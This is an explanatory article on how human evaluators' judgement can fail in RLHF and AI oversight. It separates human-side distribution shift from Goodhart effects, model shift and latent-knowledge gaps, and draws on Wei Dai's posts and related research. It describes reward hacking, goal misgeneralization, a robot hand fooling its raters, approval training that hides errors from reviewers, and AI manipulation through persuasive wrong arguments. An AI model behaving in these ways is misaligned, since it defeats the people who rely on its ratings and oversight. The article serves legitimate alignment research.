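# Human-side distribution shift, and how it differs from Goodhart effects, model distribution shift and latent-knowledge gaps

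## How human judgement steers AI training, and four ways it can fail

Developers of large AI systems rely on people to tell good output from bad. People rate a system's output, training uses the ratings to adjust the system, and more people check the result before and after release. One way this process can fail is human-side distribution shift, in which evaluators face a kind of question they have never had feedback on and judge it less reliably than familiar ones. The term comes from machine learning, where a model that does well on data resembling its training data can do badly on other data. The computer engineer Wei Dai, among others, has argued that human judgement may have the same weakness.

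A bad output with a high rating can also have other causes. Training may have pushed too hard on an imperfect measure of quality. The AI may have generalized wrongly from its training cases to new ones. Or the evaluators may have lacked a fact that the AI had. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place, so it helps to know where in the training process each one arises.

### How ratings become behaviour

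The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a base model, typically one trained to continue text from the web. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest of the process into three steps.

Developers begin by collecting ratings of the base model's outputs from evaluators, the people whose judgement trains or checks the system. For a chatbot, an evaluator usually reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Casper and colleagues write this feedback as a function of the person, the output and some random noise, but warn that this simple framework departs from reality in several ways. The noise term is the main weakness here, because only random mistakes average out when enough people rate enough outputs. If every evaluator makes the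 same mistake because the question is unfamiliar to them all, it stays in the ratings and the next step copies it.

That step fits a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would rate an output. With pairwise choices, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry ranking model, as the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Each output gets a score $R$, and the chance that an evaluator prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

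$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers use a reward model because people are slow and expensive, and the model can score far more outputs than any staff could read.

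The last part is the policy, which is the AI system itself, seen as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The reward model scores these outputs, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. Casper and colleagues report that without this penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense.

Some developers collect all the feedback before training the policy, and others keep collecting it as the policy changes. Some methods drop the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the preference data (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Current systems still use preference data. For example, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus.

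People also judge the finished system. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, call these checks assurance. They include safety evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and efforts to interpret a model's internal workings, and they take place throughout a system's life, including after release. The checks are not fully independent of training, because developers tend to test a reward model by training a policy on it and then judging the policy's output. The test therefore relies on human approval, as training does, and Casper and colleagues conclude that failures of training and evaluation will be correlated. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgement at every stage of the pipeline, from curating data to overseeing systems at work, and consider its cognitive and social properties strikingly under-examined.

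### The four problems in one example

A distribution is, loosely, the kinds of case that turn up and how often each one does. Distribution shift is a change in that mix between the setting where a person or model learned and the setting where they now work. For people, the relevant boundary is the evaluator's range, meaning the kinds of question on which feedback has formed their judgement or someone has tested it against known answers. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one wants, such as a rating or a reward model's score.

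*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates each failure on its list with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A waterworks suits the four failures here better, because bad water can look fine for a long time. Suppose a city uses an AI to propose changes to its water treatment, such as a new dose of chlorine, a different schedule for flushing the filters, or sometimes a whole new process. Engineers rate the proposals, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The city wants safe and affordable water over many years, but it measures only the engineers' ratings.

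One day the AI proposes a treatment method no engineer has seen before, in which a living microbial film largely replaces chlorine. The engineers have every document and every measurement. They look for the warning signs they learned from years of experience with chlorine plants, find none, and rate the proposal highly, though the film will fail in its second winter. This is human-side distribution shift, the extra error evaluators make because a question lies outside their range, with information, selection and the model held fixed. The error is "extra" because the same engineers also misjudge some chlorine plants.

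A strange proposal can still be good. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, human experts at first took its move 37 in the second game for a mistake, but the move turned out to be excellent. *MONA* (2025) explains that the move could be trusted because the rules of Go specify the reward perfectly. Where the reward might be wrong, a strategy that people can't understand is either a good one they never discovered or a bad one that scored well because it fell outside the range where the scoring worked. The engineers considering the microbial film cannot tell which kind it is.

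Suppose instead that every proposal is of a familiar kind, but the AI drafts a thousand of them and the city adopts the one with the highest rating. Each rating contains some error, so the top proposal is likely to be one that was rated too highly, even though nobody judged any worse than before. A Goodhart effect is this widening gap between a proxy, here the rating, and what it stands for when outputs are selected or trained to score well on the proxy. The name comes from Goodhart's law, whose popular form is that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Optimization pressure is how strongly the process selects for a high score, here by picking one draft in a thousand.

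In the third failure, the engineers rated only plants that draw on a river. River water turns cloudy when it is dirty, so the reward model learned to score clear water highly. Groundwater is clear however much arsenic it contains. When the AI proposes changes for plants fed by wells, the reward model gives high scores to proposals that any of the engineers would have rejected on seeing the arsenic figure. This can happen even with familiar treatments and few drafts. It is an example of model distribution shift, in which a reward model or policy behaves wrongly on inputs unlike its training data.

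The policy can fail in this way even if the reward model never does. The standard illustration, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells, is a video game in which an agent earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training, going to the end of the level is strongly correlated with collecting the coin. The agent learns to go to the end of the level, and it keeps doing so competently when the coin is somewhere else. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skill carries over to new situations but the intended goal doesn't. The same thing could happen at the waterworks if every good proposal in training happened to reduce the use of chlorine. A policy that had learned to reduce chlorine would keep doing so skilfully, even during a cholera outbreak.

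In the last case, a chlorine sensor at the plant's outlet has drifted and reads too high. The AI has compared its readings with the pump records, and its internal state represents the sensor as faulty. The engineers see only the dashboard, so they approve a lower dose that they would have rejected had they known about the fault. This is a latent-knowledge gap, the difference between what a model represents about a case and what its evaluators can learn about it.

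The item in Casper and colleagues' list closest to a latent-knowledge gap is partial observability. Their example is a simulated robotic hand that people trained to grasp an object while watching flat images of the scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which the evaluators could not distinguish from grasping. A latent-knowledge gap is narrower because the model must have the information that the evaluators lack, and the example doesn't show that the policy represented where the hand was in relation to the object.

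Human-side shift has no entry of its own in the same list. The closest entry is that people evaluate difficult tasks poorly even with perfect information and extended time, but a question can be difficult without being unfamiliar. Earlier work by Amodei and colleagues has the same gap. It separated reward hacking (scoring well in ways that defeat the designer's purpose) from scalable oversight (supervising well when full evaluation is impractical to do often) and from robustness to distributional shift, but it considered that shift only for the machine. Its example of a way to evaluate the correct objective was to consult a human about the situation, and the problem it identified was that doing so often is impractical. Human-side distribution shift adds the question of whether the human would give the right answer in a sufficiently strange situation.

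### Bookkeeping for the errors

Four quantities are enough to keep most of this apart. The notation is this reference's own, and other authors divide the error differently. For any one output, let

- $V$ be its true quality,
- $H^*$ the rating an evaluator would give it knowing everything the model knows about the case,
- $H$ the rating the evaluator gives it on what is visible, and
- $R$ the reward model's score.

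Then

$$V - R = (V - H^*) + (H^* - H) + (H - R)$$

The middle quantities cancel, so the equation holds for any numbers and makes no empirical claim. It is useful because anyone who uses it to explain a bad score has to say where the error came in. The first bracket is the competence gap, which is what evaluators get wrong even when they have the model's information. The second is the latent-knowledge gap, and the third is the reward model's error in predicting the evaluator. The dangerous error is a score above the true quality, which makes the terms negative.

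Invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 show how the waterworks cases differ.

| Case | $V$ | $H^*$ | $H$ | $R$ | $V-H^*$ | $H^*-H$ | $H-R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar treatment | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty sensor | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| River-trained reward model, groundwater plant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Best-rated of a thousand | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

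The four rows look identical if you compare only the true quality and the final score, as most published definitions do. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for instance, defines a reward gap as the proxy reward minus the true reward, which is $V - R$ with the sign reversed, and doesn't break it into parts. This is reasonable for a method that only has to identify where the score is untrustworthy, but it doesn't help anyone choose between retraining the reward model and telling the engineers about the sensor.

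Selection has a row in the table but no column because it creates no error of its own in any single proposal's score. It picks out the proposals in which some term, or the sum of all of them, is already large in the harmful direction. Suppose, for example, that true quality and total rating error vary independently across proposals, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and that the error averages zero. A proposal drawn at random is then rated correctly on average, but the best-rated of ten scores about 1.1 points too high, and the best-rated of a thousand about 2.3. The chosen proposal is also better than average by the same amounts, so the city gains from choosing, but only half as much as the ratings indicate.

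Which errors survive selection depends on what the process selects for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI systems that do safety research for human reviewers: training for approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those the reviewers are least likely to catch. At the waterworks, microbial films and broken sensors could therefore become more common among the top-rated proposals than among proposals at large. Casper and colleagues make a parallel point about reward models, which are typically inaccurate away from their training data, where training will move the policy. The natural question distribution, meaning the questions engineers ordinarily face, therefore differs from the induced one, meaning the questions a trained system ends up putting to them. A failure on the induced distribution may well involve both unfamiliarity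 and selection, so the definition of human-side shift holds selection fixed.

The equation ends at $R$, so it doesn't capture goal misgeneralization, which arises later, in the policy's behavior. When the policy cuts chlorine during the outbreak, nobody scores the action. If they did, the engineers would rate it terribly and a good reward model would too, so $V$ and $R$ agree. Model distribution shift therefore falls partly inside the equation, as a cause of $H - R$, and partly outside it, as goal misgeneralization.

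Distribution shift also doesn't account for all of $H - R$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. A reward model can pick up that association on ordinary inputs. If the evaluators gave long answers too much credit, the reward model has copied their judgement accurately, and the error belongs further to the left.

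### Where the bookkeeping gives out

$V$ presupposes a right answer, which exists for arsenic but may not for a choice between cheaper water and better-tasting water. Without a right answer, "the engineers' error" has no clear meaning. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human values are not a fixed target that one could observe apart from context; they differ between people and cultures and change over time. Bowkis and colleagues describe research tasks that lack clear criteria, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Casper and colleagues collect figures from three RLHF projects in which evaluators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness and some probably comes from real differences in what people want, but the percentages alone don't show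 how much comes from each. The equation is safest for questions where someone can eventually establish the answer.

$H^*$ is also ambiguous because "knowing everything the model knows" could describe several situations. The AI's evidence about the sensor could reach the engineers as a one-line warning or as forty thousand rows of pump data. They would act on the warning but very likely miss the point of the data. Voudouris and colleagues list similar distortions that psychologists have documented for decades, such as irrelevant alternatives shifting people's preferences and an initial number pulling their estimates towards it. Casper and colleagues likewise allow that limits on time and attention can leave evaluators effectively unable to observe information that is in principle available to them. Anyone measuring $H^*$ therefore has to state how the evaluators received the information, because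 a different presentation would turn part of the latent-knowledge gap into competence gap, or the reverse.

The competence gap also holds more than human-side shift. It contains facts that neither the engineers nor the AI have, such as a cracked pipe that no instrument records. It contains plain fallibility too. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries of passages and missed over half of the critical errors, although they had unlimited time. Reading a summary against its source is hardly an exotic task. Only the part of $V - H^*$ that grows as questions leave the evaluator's range counts as human-side shift, roughly

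$$\text{shift} = \text{average } |V - H^*| \text{ outside the range} \; - \; \text{average } |V - H^*| \text{ inside it}$$

for questions of equal difficulty. Finding questions that are equally difficult and differ only in familiarity is the awkward part of any numerical test.

A smaller technical limit is that the subtraction needs all four quantities in the same units, but a Bradley-Terry reward model fixes only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would change none of its predictions. Comparisons also don't record how much better one option is than the other. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always recognize that an option of type A is worth 1, but they recognize type B's value of 10 in only 40% of cases and put it at 0 in the rest. A wins most of the comparisons, though B is worth more on average. Some of what looks like error in $R$ may therefore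 come from asking evaluators to compare options.

### Unsettled labels

Researchers do not agree on the boundaries between these failures. Ji and colleagues sort most alignment failures into reward hacking and goal misgeneralization, but acknowledge that the two can be hard to tell apart. In their example, developers train a chatbot to be helpful, honest and harmless, but it sometimes gives detailed harmful answers. If such answers would receive a low reward, this looks like goal misgeneralization. But if the people labelling the training data had an incentive to rate helpful-looking detail highly, the harmful answers earn a high reward, and the same behaviour is reward hacking.

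There is also no settled way to divide reward hacking into types. *MONA* divides it by whether the hack takes one step or several. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it by whether the flaw is in the reward or in the learning environment, and calls that boundary "necessarily fuzzy". Formal definitions have gaps too. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that one semi-formal account of goal misgeneralization defines what it means for a policy to be directed at a goal, but not the low reward that is supposed to mark the failure.

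Locating the fault in the chatbot case requires looking at the ratings as well as the behaviour, because the same harmful transcript could come from any of three faults. If the labellers scored harmful detail highly, $H$ was already too high, and the fault lies with the evaluators or with what they could see. If they scored it low but the reward model scored it highly, the fault is in $H - R$. If both scored it low and the policy still produces it, the failure came after $R$.

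## The view that people judge reliably only within a familiar range

Wei Dai argued for this view in two 2018 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss AI safety. He started from the fact that machine learning models suffer from distribution shift and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered specifically to make a model fail. Evolution and upbringing also formed human judgement on a narrow set of cases, with nobody planning for the rest. Dai saw no reason to expect the human sense of what is valuable to be free of similar faults. If it has such faults, even an AI that tries to do what people want could lead them into situations where their judgement fails.

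He described several ways an AI might cause this. It could give people new powers, or move them into unfamiliar circumstances, faster than their moral understanding grows, until their value judgements become more or less random. It could offer them pleasures that are irresistible to parts of their motivation, like stronger successors to video games and social media. While trying to work out what people most want, it could in effect search for inputs on which their judgement fails. It could also respond to a request for help with a moral question by giving an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

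Only the first of these is plainly human-side shift. Searching for what people will approve of, or for what will persuade them, is selection, and it could do damage even on familiar questions. An irresistible game is a different problem, because a player may correctly judge that it is bad for them and keep playing. Dai also worried that rival AIs would manipulate people on their owners' behalf, which is even further from shift. A manipulator can easily measure whether the target has adopted the desired belief, and so can optimize for it directly. It made sense to group these dangers in a warning, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others.

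Dai granted that new technology would create strange situations even without AI, but he worried that AI would speed up technology more than the understanding of how to handle it. He drew an analogy to the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists use to sort problems by difficulty. Near the bottom are problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. He suspected that several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up progress on problems like these, while philosophical problems might be much higher in the hierarchy or outside it.

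### A game that evolves its own inhabitants

A commenter, cousin_it, trusted instinct more than reflection, and argued that people are right to reject a grand theory of society on instinct if it implies that a whole class of people must die. Dai replied that instinct was trained on very narrow data, so nobody should trust it outside that range.

Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful future computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. Dai asked whether you may shut it down, and whether saving the game first makes a difference, even if you never plan to resume. If you can't save it, does it matter that you could recreate the creatures from the random seed that produced them? Does it matter if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game, either elsewhere in the galaxy or on the same machine? Dai also asked what you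 would owe the creatures in general, such as whether you would have to give them happier lives than they would naturally have.

Ordinary moral life gives people almost no practice at this. When a person dies, an experience stops, a unique individual disappears and a future closes off, all at once and permanently, so people have never had to learn which of these makes killing wrong. The game separates them, much as the coin was separated from the end of the level for the video-game agent, and it is not obvious how people's instincts could then judge which one matters.

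The cautious policy would seem to be never to shut the game down. Dai rejected it because, if shutting the game down is in fact right, keeping it running could waste a lot of resources that might have created more value elsewhere. Let $p$ be the chance that shutting down is wrong, $L$ the loss from doing it wrongly, and $W$ the loss from wrongly leaving the game on. Refusing has the lower expected loss only if

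$$p\,L > (1-p)\,W$$

Anyone who finds this obviously true has already compared the worth of the creatures' lives with that of the computer's other possible uses, which the player didn't know how to do. If the creatures are miserable, $W$ also includes the misery. A player with one computer could perhaps reasonably err on the side of caution anyway, but an AI facing many such questions would have a harder time. Dai thought a conservative AI might be paralysed, or forced into many poor decisions that only seem safe, and that it might not be able to ask people for guidance without the risk of corrupting them.

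Another commenter tried to answer the questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, under which the wrong is irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and perspectives. Under this principle, simply shutting the game down is wrong, saving it first is fine if someone might eventually resume it, and identical copies are expendable when the resources are needed. Dai replied with a counterexample in which two different creatures live in two isolated computers, and one can press a button to destroy the other and receive a small reward. The principle seems to permit this, because the creature pressing the button loses no knowledge it ever had access to. The commenter said that the principle was never meant to cover every imaginable case.

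Dai refuted the principle by consulting his intuition about creatures sealed inside computers, a case about as alien as the game itself. He said he was very unsure of his answers, but his refutation is still awkward for the view that instinct has little authority in unfamiliar cases, because it relied on instinct. In the same discussion, Dai moved some way towards cousin_it's position and suggested that instinct and reflection act as safety checks on each other.

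### Rare faults or a small safe region

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, asked what the comparison with machine learning adds, since he thought everyone already agreed that some inputs make people behave badly. Dai replied that the comparison had raised his estimate of how many such inputs there are. He used to think that people go wrong only in rare edge cases, much like software with bugs. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of inputs, and often behave badly outside it.

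The source of the danger depends on whether people's judgement fails only in rare cases or is good only within a small region. Suppose that one in ten thousand of the arguments a person could hear would convince them of something badly wrong. Someone who hears a hundred arguments at random has about a 1% chance of hearing such an argument, but an AI that tries a hundred thousand has about ten to pick from. If faults are this rare, novelty does little harm by itself and the danger comes from the search, so the problem is mostly a Goodhart effect. If the region of good judgement is small, an AI may take its evaluators outside it without any search, by proposing one ordinary but sufficiently new thing.

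The claim that people judge reliably only within a small region is therefore the one that would make human-side shift a major problem in its own right, but it is also the less well supported of the two claims. An analogy with machine learning can make it plausible but can't show how small the region is. Dai later wrote that he would love to see research that develops the idea or gives empirical evidence of how much of a problem it is.

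### Where intuition gets its reliability

Psychology at least offers a mechanism. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fireground commanders, whose quick decisions often turned out well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition becomes reliable when the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with good enough feedback, to learn those cues.

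Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and experienced ones can sometimes detect an infection in an infant before blood tests do. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts don't, because their environment offers few stable cues to learn. Feedback can be missing even where the cues are good. Anaesthesiologists soon see the effects of what they do, but radiologists may hear little about whether their diagnoses were correct. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

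The engineers at the waterworks have good cues and good feedback for chlorine plants. Microbial films also follow regular laws, so an engineer who had run them for twenty years might judge them expertly. These engineers haven't run them, so they face human-side shift, in which the cues exist but the evaluator has never learned them. Long-range political forecasting shouldn't count as shift, because people do it badly even when the questions are familiar, and practice wouldn't help much.

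The same conditions suggest that rating experience alone is not enough to widen the range within which an evaluator judges reliably. Someone who compares chatbot answers all day but never learns which were right is more like the radiologist than the anaesthesiologist.

Kahneman and Klein also describe expertise as fractionated, meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks in their job and not at others. They may not know where the boundary lies, and their confidence is a poor guide to it, since people who lack a skill often don't know that they lack it. This is probably the best support in psychology for Dai's view, because it means that evaluators could leave their range without noticing. However, Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition rather than slow, explicit analysis, and they don't specify how quickly accuracy falls as questions become less familiar.

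### Which of the five bottlenecks are shift

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. It calls for research to amplify human feedback so that it stays reliable as AI systems produce more behaviour to monitor and increasingly work beyond unaided human expertise. The table applies the definition of human-side shift to the five bottlenecks, which the paper doesn't sort by familiarity.

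| Bottleneck | On familiar questions | Relation to human-side shift |
|---|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | Already present | Only the part that worsens on unfamiliar questions |
| Plural and contested values | Already present | Disagreement, which need not involve error |
| Limited attention and throughput | Already present | None by itself, since it concerns workload |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | Present, but experience helps | Partial, when the imagined outcome is unlike anything seen before |
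| Expertise-limited verification | Depends on the evaluator | Closest match, mixed with missing information |

Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would happen, or would have happened, under a different choice. An engineer can predict the effect of a lower chlorine dose quite well because she has seen doses go down. She would find it harder to imagine a city after ten years without chlorine, partly because she has never seen one and partly because the causal chain is long, which would make prediction harder even in familiar conditions.

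UK AISI poses expertise-limited verification as the research problem of how to get outputs that are actually good when the model is assumed to know more about the task than its human raters and any AI agents that assist them. This case needs more care because "knowing more" could mean having facts that the raters lack, which is a latent-knowledge gap, or having a skill that the raters would lack even if they had all the facts.

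A rater may also lack a skill that other people have, or one that nobody has. A rater who never studied chemistry will misjudge a routine synthesis. That counts as shift, because the question lies outside this rater's range, but the developer can fix it by hiring a chemist. Dai worries about questions that nobody has had feedback on. His game is an example, because nobody has experience of owning an accidental civilization. Of the five bottlenecks, expertise-limited verification overlaps most with human-side shift, but much of it may be the ordinary problem of choosing the wrong rater.

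### Explicit reasoning as a way out

Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the analogy between people and machine-learning models was weaker than it seemed. He was willing to believe that quick, intuitive ("system 1") value judgements would be horribly wrong anywhere outside current environments. But he didn't think this obviously held for slow, explicit ("system 2") reasoning, which should be able to detect that a situation is strange. A person who notices this can stop and say so, unlike a classifier that has to label every image.

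Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually arrive at correct judgements, given enough time and discussion with other friendly people. But he thought it could be wrong very often in the short or even medium run, and might converge only for a small fraction of people who are especially good at it. He also expected it to have its own adversarial examples, in the form of extremely persuasive wrong arguments.

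When intuition and reasoning disagree, people feel confused, and Dai agreed that this confusion is a real safety mechanism. It fails when both err in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what they already want to believe, or when one is confident enough to override the other. Confusion also doesn't tell people what to do next, which is the problem in the game. Dai thought the mechanism might often be enough to stop people from exploiting one another's weak spots, with Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible exceptions, but that it was unlikely to protect them from a much stronger optimizer.

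Shah mostly agreed about persuasive arguments but kept his main point, that explicit reasoning has generalized well to environments far from the ancestral one. He added that adversarial examples in machine learning are failures very close to the training data, since an imperceptibly altered photograph still looks ordinary to a person. They are therefore poor evidence about what happens far from that data, and human history contains a good deal of evidence that pure thought can work well far from familiar conditions.

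How much this history proves depends on how the reasoning succeeded. People who had evolved to throw spears learned to land spacecraft, but they did so through experiments, failed launches and centuries of correction. Much of the reasoning that seems to go beyond the familiar range was extending that range through feedback. People have done less well on questions that offer no such feedback. Moral philosophy, for example, hasn't converged the way ballistics has. Mathematics is the best counterexample, because proofs take people far from everyday experience without experiments, though others can check each step of a proof.

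Some factual questions also don't allow the usual trial and error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging whether an AI system is safe to deploy. That judgement has to be right the first time, because an over-optimistic assessment could put a misaligned system into use before anyone catches the mistake, and the result could be catastrophic. Shah's objection is therefore weaker here than in cases where people can try things and recover, where it is strong. Even so, a reasoner who only notices that the question is unfamiliar, and delays, has already gained something.

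### What the comparison leaves out

Christiano also objected that the details of the problem and the available solutions seemed to him quite different from those for security flaws in machine-learning models, which was why he hadn't stressed the parallel. He agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and that deliberating well is hard, in fact much harder than manipulating someone's values. He attributed the remaining disagreement to a mild difference over how important and tractable the various problems are.

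This seems right about solutions. A developer can run a model on millions of test inputs and retrain it overnight, but can't do either to a person. A person can ask what a question means, sleep on it, or consult a friend. Calling both problems "distribution shift" doesn't make the tools for one work on the other. The parallel can still be informative, because Dai was using it to estimate how often human judgement would fail, and one can learn from a comparison that a problem is larger than expected without learning how to solve it.

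Shah suggested that developers who improve safety in step with capabilities could leave the issue to the future. Dai said this made sense, but that the developers should at least acknowledge that somebody will have to solve the issue.

In the same period, Christiano distinguished two roles that people play in his alignment scheme. Some people train the system to reason and to be helpful. Later, the finished system has to help a user get what that user really wants. If the trainers judge badly, a developer can train them better or design around their weaknesses. But a developer cannot replace the user with a better-trained supervisor in the same way, because what the user wants is the standard the system is supposed to meet.

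### Whether values can be wrong about themselves

A third commenter pressed this point by asking how a person's values could be misaligned with themselves. The commenter argued that values are what alignment aims at and don't describe anything else that they could get wrong, whereas an image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon is wrong about the panda. If an objective morality differs from a person's values, the commenter added, the AI should presumably follow that morality instead.

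Dai had no formal answer, but his intuition was that human value functions make sense only over a small part of the possibilities and start behaving randomly outside it. It didn't seem right to him to treat that random behaviour as someone's real values and maximize it.

The commenter compared this to a partial function, which gives an output for only some inputs, as division gives none when the divisor is zero. But they doubted that their own values worked this way. They expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Anyone who talked them out of that indifference would probably have changed their beliefs about the situations, not their values. The commenter also thought that people struggle to choose between funding education and funding healthcare mainly because they can't predict the results.

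Dai partly conceded the point. He decided that values apply to people's mental models of physical reality rather than directly to reality itself, so a situation that is too alien may leave nothing to evaluate. Some of the problem then lies in how people build the model, which can also go wrong. He suggested that many ineffective charities are effectively adversarial examples for the part of the brain that estimates how much good an action does. He still thought that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood from familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He thought random extrapolations were more like the cosmic ray case, and hoped that people could use philosophical reasoning to find out whether there is a right way to extrapolate.

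Human-side shift is defined in terms of the gap between true quality $V$ and a fully informed rating $H^*$, so the dispute decides whether there is any error to measure. When the question is whether a microbial film will fail in its second winter, $V$ exists, and the city can learn it by waiting two winters. If the commenter is right about values, then for a pure value question, however strange, $V$ equals $H^*$ and the gap is zero by definition.

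If Dai is right, $V$ is undefined outside the region, so the subtraction can't be done. But a training process will still collect $H^*$, because people who are asked for a rating usually give one, and the policy will pursue these more or less arbitrary numbers as competently as it pursues anything else. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes, would say that $V$ is defined everywhere and that $H^*$ might be far from it. On that view the error is real, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

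The commenter was surely right that much apparent uncertainty about values is uncertainty about facts. If the player of the game learned that the creatures don't feel anything, most of Dai's questions would matter much less. But facts probably wouldn't settle all of them. The player could know everything about random seeds and still not know whether recreating a creature counts as keeping it alive.

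Another commenter argued that either people can never identify the situations in which their values fail, and the problem is hopeless, or they can, and their complete values were never really at fault. But people may be unable to identify an error while they are making it, even if it can be identified later or by someone else. Gamblers, for example, often recognize in the morning a mistake they couldn't recognize at the table, and their friends may have recognized it all along.

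When a question has no existing answer to recover, people have to construct one. In mathematics, for example, the factorial is defined for whole numbers, so 3! is 6 and 4! is 24. That definition doesn't determine ½!, and infinitely many smooth curves pass through the known points. Only one of them keeps the rule $x! = x \cdot (x-1)!$ true for the positive numbers in between and has a logarithm that never bends downwards. That curve gives ½! a value of about 0.886, so the answer is not arbitrary once somebody has chosen these requirements. People extending their values would need similar requirements, such as agreement with their firm judgements about familiar cases, but they don't agree on what the full set should be.

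Even without a right answer, some tests are possible. One is to ask people whether a player may suspend a program indefinitely, and then whether a player may end a world, when both descriptions fit the same act. If their answers change with the wording, at least one of the answers doesn't express a settled value. Consistent answers don't prove that a value is settled, because an answer can be stable and still be an accident. The results are also harder to interpret if the people have been talking to an AI. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris and colleagues point out that technology has changed people's values many times before, and ask how alignment should deal with the changes that come from interacting with AI. If a person's answers become stable after a month of talking to an AI, the person may have grown wiser, or the repeated conversations may just have shaped their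 answers.

### Building systems that extend values

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, studies what happens to values when the concepts behind them stop fitting, which he called "model splintering" in 2020. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), he proposes giving AI systems an explicit ability to extend human values to new situations.

Armstrong contrasts this with what he calls naive generalization, which applies a learned category unchanged to new situations. For example, an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background will keep relying on snow. In guided generalization, people notice such failures and patch them one at a time. Armstrong doubts that these patches will ever give the system the missing ability, or at least that they will do so before it learns to deceive.

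He thinks values need this more than factual beliefs do. A system with a bad model of the world makes wrong predictions, and it can repair or discard its concepts in response. It might predict better without the concept of a human being. Values have no such outside test, and it would be a disaster if an AI dropped "human" from its values because the concept had stopped being useful. Some concept has to keep filling the role of "human" in the AI's values, even in a world where the old definition no longer fits.

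Armstrong divides the ability into three components. First, the system has to detect that its situation has become unfamiliar in a way that matters for values. Second, it has to work out which features of the new situation should affect the decision. Third, it has to make a good decision and keep criticizing and improving it, including with outside feedback. He considers the first component valuable by itself, because a system that detects such a change can stop or ask someone.

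Armstrong illustrates the second component with an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes answers by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong redescribes the chicken as a small, pale fellow whom Diogenes grips by the neck and argues is too stupid to be human. From that description, most people would side with the fellow. When Armstrong tried it on Claude Fable 5, the model recognized the allusion to Plato and Diogenes but still took the fellow for a human and didn't ask whether he might be a chicken. One informal prompt is weak evidence about a model, and many people would fail too. But the example does show how much a judgment can depend on a description that somebody chose beforehand, and an evaluator reading an AI's summary of its own proposal is in much the same position.

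Armstrong and Shah both think people can notice when they are out of their depth, but they explain this ability differently. Shah attributed it to explicit reasoning. Armstrong thinks it is largely instinctive and inaccessible to introspection, and cites Klein's research on experts in support. If Armstrong is right, the ability may depend on experience, and Kahneman and Klein give some reason to fear that it is weakest in people new to a domain.

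The research is at an early stage. Armstrong's planned outputs include rigorous solutions to the three components, demonstrations on toy problems and public benchmarks. He concedes that nobody could build a system that generalizes only values, so success would make AI more capable in general. He accepts this risk because he expects AI to become powerful without explicit generalization but doesn't expect it to become aligned that way. He would also rather add the ability to a weak system than to a strong one.

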